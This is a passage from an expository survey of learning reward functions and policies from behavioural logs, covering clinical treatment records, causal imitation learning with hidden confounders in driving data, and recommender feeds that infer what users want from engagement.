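In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) compared sepsis, which has fairly clear guidelines, above all to give antibiotics, with hypotension, for which many intensive-care units have no protocol. They inferred a reward from all the records, removed the half of patients whose treatment departed most from it, and inferred the reward again. The estimated benefit of standardising treatment differed by race, insurance and marital status in hypotension, but did not differ significantly by any of these in sepsis. They suggest that guidelines leave less room for bias in sepsis.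 This is indirect evidence, because they did not measure how much choice doctors had.

Removing unusual decisions also weakens overlap, because those are the records that show what happens under less common treatments. It assumes that the majority is right, but Bovenzi and colleagues found no relation between removing a patient from the data and that patient's death in hospital for either condition, so there is little sign that the removed decisions were worse.

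The first two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together, because the more of a doctor's reasons the record contains, the more fully it determines the treatment and the less overlap remains. Estimation works best when similar patients receive different treatments for reasons unrelated to their prognosis, such as which doctor was on duty. But if those doctors have different priorities, a single reward function describes an average of those priorities.

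The third assumption is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome is the one the named treatment would produce. This requires each label to refer to one treatment. Chang and colleagues sorted doses into four levels and divided time into two-hour windows, so a "medium" dose covers a range of amounts given at different moments. Suppose 20% of patients die after a dose at the bottom of that range and 30% after one at the top. A hospital that uses both equally often will record a death rate of 25%, while one that uses the lower dose four times in five will record 22%. An estimate from the first hospital would be wrong for the second, even with identical patients. Treatments that take longer than two hours to work cause a similar error, because the patient's next condition is recorded before their effect appears.

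### Two chances to get the estimate right

An analyst can correct for severity by predicting how each kind of patient would fare or by weighting the records, and either approach fails if its model is wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines them. To estimate mortality if everyone received treatment, it computes

$$\hat\psi=\operatorname{avg}\Big[\hat m(x)+\frac{A}{\hat e(x)}\,\{y-\hat m(x)\}\Big].$$

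Here $x$ is the patient's severity, $\hat m(x)$ is predicted mortality under treatment, and $\hat e(x)$ is the estimated probability of treatment. $A$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and $y$ is 1 for patients who died and 0 for survivors. The second term corrects the predictions using their errors on treated patients.

Suppose the analyst in the opening example predicts 33% mortality for every patient, whatever their severity, but has the right treatment probabilities. Among the 80 treated severe patients there were 32 deaths against a predicted 26.4, an excess of 5.6, which counts as 7 after weighting by 1.25. Among the 20 treated mild patients there was 1 death against a predicted 6.6, a shortfall of 5.6, which counts as 28 after weighting by 5. The net correction is 21 fewer deaths per 200 patients, or 10.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 33% to 22.5%.

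| Predicted mortality if treated | Probability of treatment | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right (40% and 5%) | Wrong (50% for everyone) | 22.5% |
| Wrong (33% for everyone) | Right (80% and 20%) | 22.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 33% |

If the predictions are correct, their errors average zero in each group, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If both models ignore severity, the method returns the raw figure. The method cannot correct for unrecorded severity, because it affects both models, and it does not help when there is no overlap.

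For a series of treatments, the correction applies to each decision in turn, and the weights can multiply, as in ordinary importance weighting. The debiased estimates of van der Laan and colleagues extend this kind of correction to inferred rewards.

### Have doctors confirmed the inferred priorities?

Bica and colleagues compared their weights with published guidelines, and Chang and colleagues compared their curves with guidelines and the clinician-designed reward. For comparison, Bovenzi and colleagues used the consensus in the records, and Benac and colleagues used the doctors' recorded actions. None of the four studies asked doctors whether the inferred priorities matched their own. Agreement with a guideline is limited evidence, because doctors may follow it without sharing its priorities, and researchers can more easily recognise a result they expected.

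Other recent work has focused on finding better treatment policies. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used records of 19,711 patients with sepsis and 7,234 with diabetes. It applies a rule to identify decisions that led to immediate harm when better options were evident. The method learns one policy from these decisions and a better one from the rest, mixes the two to get a third, and infers a reward that explains the ranking of the three. For sepsis, estimated mortality was 19.6% lower under the resulting policy than under the best comparison method. The reward partly reflects the researchers' rule, so it does not purely describe what doctors want. The rule also risks confounding, because doctors may choose a drastic treatment when they expect the patient to get worse.

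Bica and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes a doctor's priorities stay the same throughout a patient's stay. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, drops this assumption. For example, a doctor may first try to keep a patient alive and later try to wean the patient off a ventilator. Islam's method divides each stay into phases with their own reward functions, and it made better predictions than methods with a fixed reward on three sets of clinical records. This does not show that the phases match changes in doctors' aims, because extra reward functions can also account for unrecorded changes in the patient. Islam also ran a live classroom trial of a related method, in which a policy learned from students' decisions improved test scores.

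In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), Tan, Chan and colleagues inferred a reward function from the discharge summaries doctors wrote after treatment. A language model read the summaries and scored each patient's course from 1, for death after rapid deterioration, to 5, for a good recovery. The researchers then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to stays with higher scores. Three clinicians checked the language model's scoring by independently scoring 150 summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with the clinicians was 0.910, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.917.

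This is good evidence that the scores reflect how clinicians judge a patient's course. It does not test the reward for individual treatments, which the method infers from the treatments that accompanied good and bad courses. For instance, the learned reward penalised higher doses of fluids and vasopressors in less severely ill patients. Those doses may have been unnecessary, or doctors may have given them to patients who were sicker than the 48 recorded variables indicated. Tan and colleagues found similar relations between the reward and patients' outcomes in records from Amsterdam, but the same confounding could affect those records.

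A more direct check would be to show doctors pairs of predicted outcomes, such as a faster recovery with a higher risk of kidney damage and a slower recovery with a lower risk, and ask which they would choose. If the inferred weights predicted their answers, this would support the weights without relying on estimates of treatment effects. The choice set would also be certain, because the doctors would see both options. Their answers might still differ from the choices they make at work when they are tired and other patients are waiting.

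Doctors' agreement would show that the weights describe them, but not that a hospital should adopt those weights. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) similarly notes that learning a reward from preferences still requires a choice of values. It recommends testing whether small changes in the reward lead to very different policies. It also advises against representing forbidden treatments only as large penalties, because a planner may still choose one if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

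Where hospitals already use AI recommendations, *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes also learning from cases in which clinicians override them. An override reveals at least one option that the clinician knew about and rejected, which an ordinary treatment record does not. The aim is for overrides to become rarer as the recommendations improve, but they could also become rarer because clinicians stop questioning the system.

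## Drivers who saw what the camera missed

The methods for doctors' records assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the choice and its outcome. This assumption fails in an example from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022), in which drone footage of a motorway shows the position and speed of every car but not the tail lights. Drivers watch the tail lights of the car in front, so the footage lacks one of their reasons for braking.

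Suppose a driver brakes exactly when the light on the car ahead is on, but the camera doesn't record the light. If the light is on half the time at any given gap and speed, the film shows her braking half the time at every gap and speed. A clone that learns this frequency perfectly brakes at random, so it does the wrong thing half the time. In a numerical example by Zhang and colleagues, the driver always scores 1 and the clone averages 0.5. A longer film would not help, because the clone's braking probabilities already match the recorded frequencies.

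Inferring a reward function does not avoid the problem. Under softmax choice, an analyst would conclude that a driver who brakes half the time doesn't care whether she brakes. Rust's model allows for unrecorded reasons by including shocks. This can be enough to predict how often people will act, but a planner that takes over the driving has to act at the right times.

### When copying still works

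Zhang and colleagues provide a test that uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The analyst picks a set of recorded inputs that the learner will have before it acts, and then takes three steps:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
2. Trace all the remaining paths between the action and the reward, whichever way their arrows point.
3. Check that the chosen inputs close every path. An input closes a path that runs through it, with one exception. Where two arrows point into the same variable, the path is closed from the start, and choosing that variable or one of its effects as an input opens it.

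If some set of inputs passes, the learner can get the same distribution of rewards as the driver by copying how often she takes each action given those inputs. The analyst doesn't need to know the reward function. If no set passes, the diagram alone cannot guarantee this result.

On the motorway, the light affects both whether the driver brakes and whether braking is right. Because the light is unrecorded, the path through it from braking to reward stays open, and the test fails. If the driver had slowed down to look at a billboard with no bearing on the reward, there would be no such path, and copying how often she brakes would earn as much reward as she does.

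Because of the exception in step 3, an extra input can make a clone worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this with data adapted from real drone recordings. In their version, the film also shows whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car responds to the unrecorded light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. A clone that uses the left car as a clue to the light will therefore also vary its speed with the weather, which the driver did not do. The distance between the clone's distribution of rewards and the driver's was 0.0018 without the extra input and 0.2937 with it, where 0 is a perfect match.

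The analyst can sometimes use the numbers in the record when the diagram alone is not enough. Suppose the reward depends only on the following distance, which the film shows, and drivers keep a safe distance 80% of the time. If the analyst can work out that gentle acceleration leads to a safe distance 90% of the time and hard acceleration 50%, then accelerating gently 75% of the time reproduces the drivers' 80%. In a synthetic test, Zhang and colleagues' version of this method came within 0.063 of the expert's distribution of rewards, compared with 0.190 for plain cloning.

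### Several decisions in a row

In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) extend the test to a series of decisions. Their first example is a driver who reacts to car horns, which cameras do not record. If the video shows all the surrounding cars, the learner can work out when a horn would sound and match the driver's score of 1. If the video has no view to the side, every policy scores 0.5. A missing signal does no harm if the learner can reconstruct it from the recorded data.

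Testing each decision separately can be too strict. For example, drivers might hear on the radio which of two lanes is closed ahead and move to the open one. When they later reach a sign showing the closure, they stay in their lane because it is already the right one. A learner with no radio can only guess at the first decision, so that decision fails the test. But the guess does no harm if the learner then picks its lane by the sign. The film fits that rule and the habit of staying in lane equally well, but a learner that copies the habit runs into the closure half the time.

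Kumor and colleagues' algorithm finds such solutions by starting with the last decision and working backwards. Before it checks a decision, it replaces the driver's later decisions with the learner's. The researchers compared ways of choosing inputs on four diagrams, with 10,000 random models for each. On the three diagrams where imitation is possible, inputs from the sequential test left an average gap of 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points between the learner's reward and the expert's, about what sampling error would cause. The gap was up to 0.26 points with every recorded input, and up to 0.27 with only the inputs the expert had used. On the fourth diagram, no choice of inputs guarantees a match, and only the causal tests detected this.

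These gaps are small because they are averages over random models, most of which depend little on the hidden cause. The horn example shows how large the loss can be in a bad case. The main practical difficulty is that the analyst has to supply the diagram. For a log of strangers' driving, the analyst has to list the signals the drivers might have reacted to, and omitting one can make the test pass when it should fail.

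### The lamp on the dashboard

A clone can also go wrong by using something that the camera recorded and the driver ignored. Suppose a camera inside the car films the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes once in a minute of film, recorded at 10 frames a second. The rule "brake if the lamp was on in the last frame" is wrong in only two of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is 99.7% accurate. But a clone that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the lamp is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

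De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this fault causal confusion in 2019. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) describe it as a spurious correlation between the expert's actions and features of earlier states that did not cause those actions. The clones that Spencer and colleagues discuss, which repeated their own previous action, have the same fault.

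Covering the lamp would fix this clone. A causal diagram would also exclude the lamp, because no arrow runs from it to the driver's decision to brake. Choosing which inputs to exclude is harder when the inputs are thousands of unlabelled pixels. The footage alone gives little reason to exclude the lamp, because the lamp predicts braking so well, but a short test drive would reveal the fault.

### When a hidden cause becomes more common

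A car that learns from drone footage may have its own front camera, so it can see tail lights that the footage doesn't show. It still has to work out how those lights affected the drivers who were filmed. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation, in which a cause of the demonstrated behaviour is missing from the recorded data but visible to the learner when it acts.

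Suppose drivers in the film brake on 20% of occasions. The tail lights may have been on 20% of the time, with drivers braking when they were on, or on 80% of the time, with drivers braking when they were off. If the car's own camera finds lights on 20% of the time, and the analyst can assume the same for the film, only the first explanation fits. If the film may come from much heavier traffic, both fit. Common sense rules out the second explanation for tail lights, but it may not help with a less familiar cause.

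Importance weighting cannot correct for this shift, because the film does not record the lights. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the shift can make the log useless for imitation. Their theorem applies if the hidden cause doesn't affect where actions lead and can take at least as many values as there are actions. There are then two policies that no one can tell apart using the log, each of which is the best possible under one reward function and the worst possible under another. The theorem does not show that every log leads to a disaster.

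The result reverses if the hidden cause affects only where actions lead, and not the reward. Any policy that reproduces the frequencies in the log is then optimal, provided that the log covers every value of the cause that occurs in deployment. Tennenholtz and colleagues checked this on a 15-by-15 grid, where the expert's log left out the position of the walls. The learner could see the walls in deployment, and it did about as well whether or not some layouts had become more common. If the cause does affect the reward, but changes it by at most $\epsilon$, a policy that matches the log falls short of the optimum by at most $2\epsilon$.

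Limiting the size of the shift also helps, but only if the limit is tight. Suppose the odds of each hidden cause differ between the log and deployment by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. Then the right policy's frequencies differ from the log's by at most $\Gamma-1$. A limit of $\Gamma = 1.1$ excludes many policies, but a limit of $\Gamma = 2$ excludes essentially none, because two frequencies can never differ by more than 1.

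The log becomes useful again when the car receives a reward after each action. The car can then learn from the rewards that it should brake when the light is on, and the log is needed only to speed up learning. Tennenholtz and colleagues add a bonus for behaving like the expert and reweight the expert's rollouts to match the learner's current behaviour as closely as possible. They prove that the method reaches an optimal policy whatever the shift, but not that the log speeds up learning.

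Their experiments suggest that it often does. In four simulated care tasks (feeding, dressing, bathing and giving a drink), the log left out the patient's size, impairment and preferences. Learning from rewards and the log together produced better policies than learning from rewards alone, and reweighting could improve them considerably when the patients in the log differed from those the policy was used on. In a simulated recommender system, the log held 100 expert rollouts but omitted the users' 20 features. Imitation without rewards was optimal when the users were similar to those in the log. It was disastrous when their distribution was the mirror image of the log's, even though the policy still scored well on the training measure.

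An analyst with a passive log seldom has such rewards, since IRL is meant to infer them. Ratings or complaints might serve instead, if the analyst is willing to assume that these measure what people want.

### Two boxes

A hidden cause can also lead a learner to mistake its own actions for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

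A model trained on this log correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random. If it picks box 1, its predicted probability that the prize is there rises from 50% to 100%, because every box opened in the log contained the prize. It would be just as certain about box 2 if it picked that instead. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

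The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$. Let $\theta$ be the position of the prize, $a$ the chosen box and $o$ what the box turns out to contain. When the expert chooses, the correct update is

$$\text{new belief in }\theta\;\propto\;\text{old belief in }\theta\,\times\,P(o\mid a,\theta)\,\times\,P(a\mid\theta).$$

The last term is the probability that an expert who knows $\theta$ would choose $a$. The calculation includes it when the expert acts, but $do(a)$ removes it. When the model picks at random, its choice gives no information about the prize, and without this term the probability stays at 50% until the box is open. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) makes the same distinction with a lawn sprinkler, which is evidence about the season if you see that it is on, but not if you turn it on yourself.

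With the boxes, opening one soon corrects the error, but in longer tasks the error can outweigh the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model plays machine 3 and loses, it should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But a model that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it also multiplies those odds by six, so each loss doubles them. In one run of 20 rounds, machine 1 was the best, but the model played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times in all. Two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines, and in all three runs it was mostly playing the best one by the end.

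A model can learn the correct update in training if an expert who knows the hidden cause says what they would do after each of the model's own actions. This resembles DAgger, although a clone that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger, and here even a perfect predictor goes wrong. An analyst with only a finished log can't ask the expert, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such a log as an open problem. The analyst needs a hypothesis about the hidden cause to calculate the update. The problem matters less when the observations quickly reveal the cause.

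Researchers disagree about how self-delusion relates to the motorway problem. Ortega and colleagues call it unrelated to confounding in observed data, while Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, write that Zhang and colleagues had already described the same problem. Self-delusion and the motorway problem both arise because the expert knew something that the log lacks, but they cause different errors. No learner can beat 50% on its first choice of box, just as no learner can brake at the right moments without seeing the light. Self-delusion also makes the learner falsely certain, which distorts its later choices, but the learner can avoid this additional error.

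### Adding the learner's own actions

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates self-delusion. Suppose the model opens 1,000 boxes, and the analyst adds the results to 1,000 records from the expert. About 75% of the opened boxes in the combined data contain the prize, compared with about 50% of those the model opened. The 50% figure is the correct prediction for the model's own choices.

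The same remedy works when the log doesn't record how skilled the people in it were. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart at the start wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the log comes from people who played at random, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a model that imitates winners will usually start with a heart. It would do better to start with a diamond, because it would then copy the winners who played two more diamonds, and always win. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of its games that start with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

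This approach requires letting the model act and recording whether it succeeded, which is easy in a card game but risky on a motorway.

### Older history as an instrument

Some corrections require only the log. Shao and colleagues distinguish causes the expert saw from those the expert did not see. In their example, airline staff set profit margins according to the season and special events. The fares in the log also include fluctuating operating costs, which the staff did not know when they set the margins. An imitator should try to infer the season and respond as the staff did, but filter out the effect of the costs.

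A windy road shows why the second kind of cause is a problem. Suppose a driver turns the wheel 2 degrees to the right for every 10 centimetres that the car is left of centre. Gusts push the car to the left, and for every 10 centimetres they push it, they also pull the wheel 1 degree to the left. If half the variation in the car's position comes from the present gust and half from where the car was earlier, an ordinary regression finds a correction of only 1.5 degrees per 10 centimetres, and a clone that learned this would steer back too weakly.

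The car's earlier position can serve as an instrumental variable. It affects the present position, is unrelated to the present gust, and affects the steering only through the present position. The analyst predicts the present position from the earlier one, then estimates how the steering changes with that prediction. The gusts average out, so the estimate is the correct 2 degrees.

Shao and colleagues use the whole history up to a few steps ago as the instrument. Their method learns to simulate the recent steps from the older ones, then fits a policy to the simulated results. The policy takes the history as its input, so it can also infer some of what the expert saw, such as the season. They tested it on a simulated airline and three simulated robots, with 40 rollouts of 500 steps each. Plain cloning did little better than acting at random, and adding the history did not help. A method that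 removed the noise but ignored what the expert saw did moderately well, and theirs did best.

The method assumes that the noise simply adds to the intended action and fades after a known number of steps. Longer-lasting noise forces the analyst to use older history, which is less informative about the present. When the noise in the airline test lasted 20 steps, the new method barely outperformed the one that ignored what the expert saw. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that analysts generally cannot verify how long the noise lasts, and that the method doesn't suit medicine, where such effects seldom simply add up. The method also returns only a policy, not a reward function.

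### Causal IRL and bounds

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, show that even with a correct causal diagram, one cannot determine a policy's return from a log when the reward function is unknown. They therefore set the more modest goal of finding a policy that performs at least as well as the expert.

Partial knowledge of the reward can be enough to do better than the driver. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between a long and a short following distance and, because of unrecorded errors, ends up with the long one 90% of the time. Suppose the long distance gives a reward of $\alpha$ and the short one gives 0, so the driver's average reward is $0.9\alpha$. If the analyst knows only that $\alpha$ is positive, always keeping the long distance gives $\alpha$, which is more than the driver gets. If $\alpha$ could be negative, the analyst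 can be sure of doing as well as the driver only by copying her 90% rate. Causal versions of IRL combine this kind of knowledge with a causal diagram. According to Shao and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues (2023) extended the graphical conditions for imitation to IRL.

When the assumptions needed for a single answer are too strong, the analyst can calculate bounds. Suppose drivers always act correctly, and in some recorded situation they brake 80% of the time for reasons the film does not show. Always braking would then be right between 80% and 100% of the time, because in the other 20% of cases it may have been harmful or merely unnecessary. For never braking, the range is 20% to 100%. A cautious analyst would choose to brake because its worst case is better. Recording the tail lights would narrow these ranges, but more of the same film would not. Shao and colleagues report that Ruan and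 colleagues (2024) developed imitation methods for problems where the data allow only a range.

### Using the driver's intention

If a person is still present when the system is in use, her intended action can supply the missing information. For example, if a car detects the driver moving her foot to the brake, that is indirect evidence that the light in front is on. In Zhang and colleagues' numerical example, a system that followed her intended action would score 1 instead of 0.5.

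Bareinboim and colleagues show that an intention can be useful even when it is wrong. In their example, a shop manager's plan to reorder stock depends on conditions that the ordering system cannot observe. The manager's plans are consistently bad, so the best policy always does the opposite, and it earns more than any policy that ignores the manager. The system has to observe rewards to learn this, because it cannot tell from the plans alone whether they are good.

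A system that relies on a person's intentions needs her to stay involved, so Bareinboim and colleagues also study systems that may consult a person only part of the time. In their simulations, a system limited to consulting the person on 10% of occasions did slightly better than a fully automatic one, and a system with a 90% limit came close to the best possible result.

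## Users of feeds and chatbots that shape their options

A social media platform infers what a user likes from the posts she opens, and its recommendation system trains on those reactions to choose what to show her next. She can react only to posts the platform shows her, whereas a navigation app may influence a driver's route but leaves her free to take any other road. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), people write about 400 million posts a day on X, and each user reads a few hundred, or roughly one in a million.

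### What the feed leaves out

Suppose a platform starts by showing a new user ten posts about politics and ten about gardening. In the long run, she would open 40% of the political posts and 50% of the gardening ones. By chance, she opens five of the ten political posts and three of the ten gardening posts, so the platform now shows her only politics. After a thousand more posts, its estimate for politics is close to the correct 40%. Its estimate for gardening is still 30%, because she has seen no more gardening posts, so it continues to show her only politics. She had a 17% chance of opening three or fewer of the ten gardening posts, so a result this low is not rare.

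Chatbot logs have similar gaps. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier version of the system selected what users saw, so developers know the outcomes only for those selections. For example, if a service sends hard questions to its larger model, that model can look worse in the log than the smaller one.

A platform can restore some coverage by filling a few places in the feed with random posts. If one post in 20 is random, a user who reads 300 posts a day sees 15 random ones. If 2% of all posts are about gardening, about two of the random posts she sees each week will be too, which will eventually correct the estimate. But she would see a random post on a subject that makes up one post in 100,000 only about once in 18 years. With 42 million daily users, the platform would show such posts at random about 6,300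 times a day, so it could learn how people respond to the subject on average, but hardly anything about how she does.

The platform can also record the probability with which it showed each post. Suppose a user opens 60% of posts in the evening and 20% in the morning, whatever they are about. The platform fills 90% of the evening places and 10% of the morning places with cookery posts, and the rest with gardening posts. With equal numbers of places in the morning and evening, she opens 56% of the cookery posts and 24% of the gardening posts, and seems to prefer cookery. Importance weighting with the recorded probabilities brings both figures to 40%.

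### Building a product around the loop

Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, propose using the loop deliberately. Their method uses IRL to infer the users' reward function from a log, changes how the system responds so that users can get more of that reward, then collects a new log and repeats. The changes are gradual so that users can adapt. The method worked in two simulated systems. It assumes that users have roughly the same goal, that they act to achieve it, and that they keep using a system because they get something out of it.

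The way options are displayed can affect the inferred reward. An earlier study, *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li and de Rijke, 2017), applied maximum entropy IRL to real records of 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum, where each stop presented three objects in order. For children, the first object had a weight of 0.94 and the other two had weights of 0.71 and 0.74. For adults, the three weights were nearly equal. Li and de Rijke suggest that most children looked only at the objects that came first. If so, the weights partly describe the museum's arrangement, and a designer who used them to choose new exhibits would mistake the effect of an object's position for its appeal.

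### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Random displays can show what a user will open, but she may regret opening it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person scrolling through a feed as an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability $p$. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self gets an average value of $v$ from each post until it has had enough, and nothing after that. The probability that it has had enough after any given post is $1-q$. For each post she views, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could have been doing.

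She therefore views $1/(1-q)$ posts on average that she wanted, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that she didn't. If she opens the app at all, the expected number of posts $T$ and her expected welfare $S$, as the reflective self judges it, are

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the moreishness of the content. Take $v=1.3$ and $W=1$, and suppose the platform tries two changes to its feed:

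| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Posts viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.917 | 0 | 12 | 3.6 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.67 | 12 | 1.0 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 10 posts to 12, so the platform cannot tell from session length which change helped her. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until $p$ reaches 0.75, where her welfare is zero. Beyond that point the reflective self, which knows what will happen once she starts scrolling, stops opening the app, and the platform's use would collapse after rising steadily.

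Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. Suppose $v$ rises with moreishness, so that $v=1.3+0.4p$. Welfare then peaks at 4.0 when $p=0.5$, compared with 3.0 when $p=0$. Sessions are longest at $p=0.87$, where welfare is again zero.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from its inference and would remain even if it sold no advertising. Longer use can mislead the platform even about a user who has no impulsive self. Suppose one series takes ten episodes to explain something, with each episode worth 1.2 to her, and another takes five, with each worth 1.5. The first gives her a welfare of 2.0 and the second gives her 2.5, so she is better off with the series she spends fewer episodes watching.

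IRL can produce the same mistake when it treats continuing as a deliberate choice. The serial-fiction study, for instance, measured the value of a point in a story by how rarely readers quit there. That estimate would be too high if some of them read on by impulse.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay. If a user says 10 posts and the log shows 12, then $p/(1-p)$ is 2 and $p$ is about 0.67. Asking users after each session how satisfied they were is less reliable. A theorem in the same paper shows that satisfaction eventually falls with session length if $p$ is greater than $q$ and eventually rises if $p$ is smaller. In the third row of the table $p$ is smaller, so among long sessions the longest would get the best ratings, even though moreishness has reduced the user's welfare by two-thirds.

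### Inferring what lies behind the behaviour

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms should infer people's mental states as well as predict their behaviour. They give the example of a pantry that restocks itself and learns that its owner finishes every bag of crisps. She used to buy only small bags because she knew she would eat whatever was there. The pantry orders larger ones, so she eats more than she wants to. A longer record would improve the pantry's predictions of what she will eat, but it would not show which purchases she regrets.

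Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare behaviour to a sonar echo, which can be used to work out the distance to an object only if one knows how sound travels in water. Interpreting behaviour similarly requires knowledge of psychology, which affects what a log should contain. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, yet they know of no algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses that allows for fatigue. The training data typically omit how long the radiologist had been working.

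One proposal is to compare behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. Suppose users are 20% less likely to click on posts by friends from another ethnic group than on other friends' posts, but only 10% less likely to comment on them. In a fully considered choice, the gap might disappear or level off at 8%. The log contains no such choices, so predicting the gap requires a theory of how the bias works, and psychologists have seldom made their theories precise enough for this.

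They also propose surveying a small sample of users and applying the results to the large log. If a survey found that 50-year-olds regret eating crisps and teenage athletes don't, the pantry could treat the two groups differently without surveying every owner. This assumes that the relation between behaviour and regret is the same for people outside the survey, and that considered answers are the right standard. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and accept that nobody can measure these directly.

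### Teaching an algorithm by refusing

Users may also try to correct the platform themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to start on an item, the impulsive self decides how long to continue, and the platform maximises the time spent. In one example, a user wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer who distracts her. She listens to the singer for longer, so the platform gets more of her time by playing the singer.

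Suppose calm music is worth 10 points to her and the singer is worth 8, and most other listeners prefer the singer. If she accepts the singer, she gets 8 points at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and 10 points at every later step, because in the model a listener who preferred the singer would never refuse, so one refusal reveals what she wants. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, refusing is better if $10\gamma>8$. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which must satisfy

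$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}>\frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}}-r_{\text{singer}}}=\frac{10}{10-8}=5.$$

A listener who looks fewer than five steps ahead accepts the singer every time, so the platform never gets evidence that she wanted something else. If the singer were worth 9 points, the listener would have to look ten steps ahead to turn the singer down.

A "not what I wanted" button makes this easier, even if pressing it loses her a point and brings no direct benefit. If she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, she can press the button and still accept the singer just under half the time, because at that rate the platform earns more by playing calm music. The step on which she corrects the platform now gives her about $4-1=3$ points instead of none, and the necessary horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The horizon would fall to 3 if pressing the button took away no points,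 and the button would not help if it took away 4 or more.

The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. A real platform would probably need more than one refusal to infer what a user wants. Shirali cites evidence that people adjust their behaviour to influence recommendations, so a feed's log is partly a demonstration meant for the platform. If a user turns down a singer to influence later recommendations, a learner that took her refusal literally would conclude that she prefers silence to that singer.

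### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

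Twitter ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. The tweets it selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the most recent tweets. They were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the user's political opponents. Users felt worse about their opponents after reading the selected tweets.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall they slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter had selected, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets the preference was reversed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with its ranking than with the most recent tweets first. The ranking therefore did well on the logged measure even though it selected political tweets that users said they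 wanted less. In a later study of the feeds of 715 American users, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also trace a mismatch with people's stated values to engagement.

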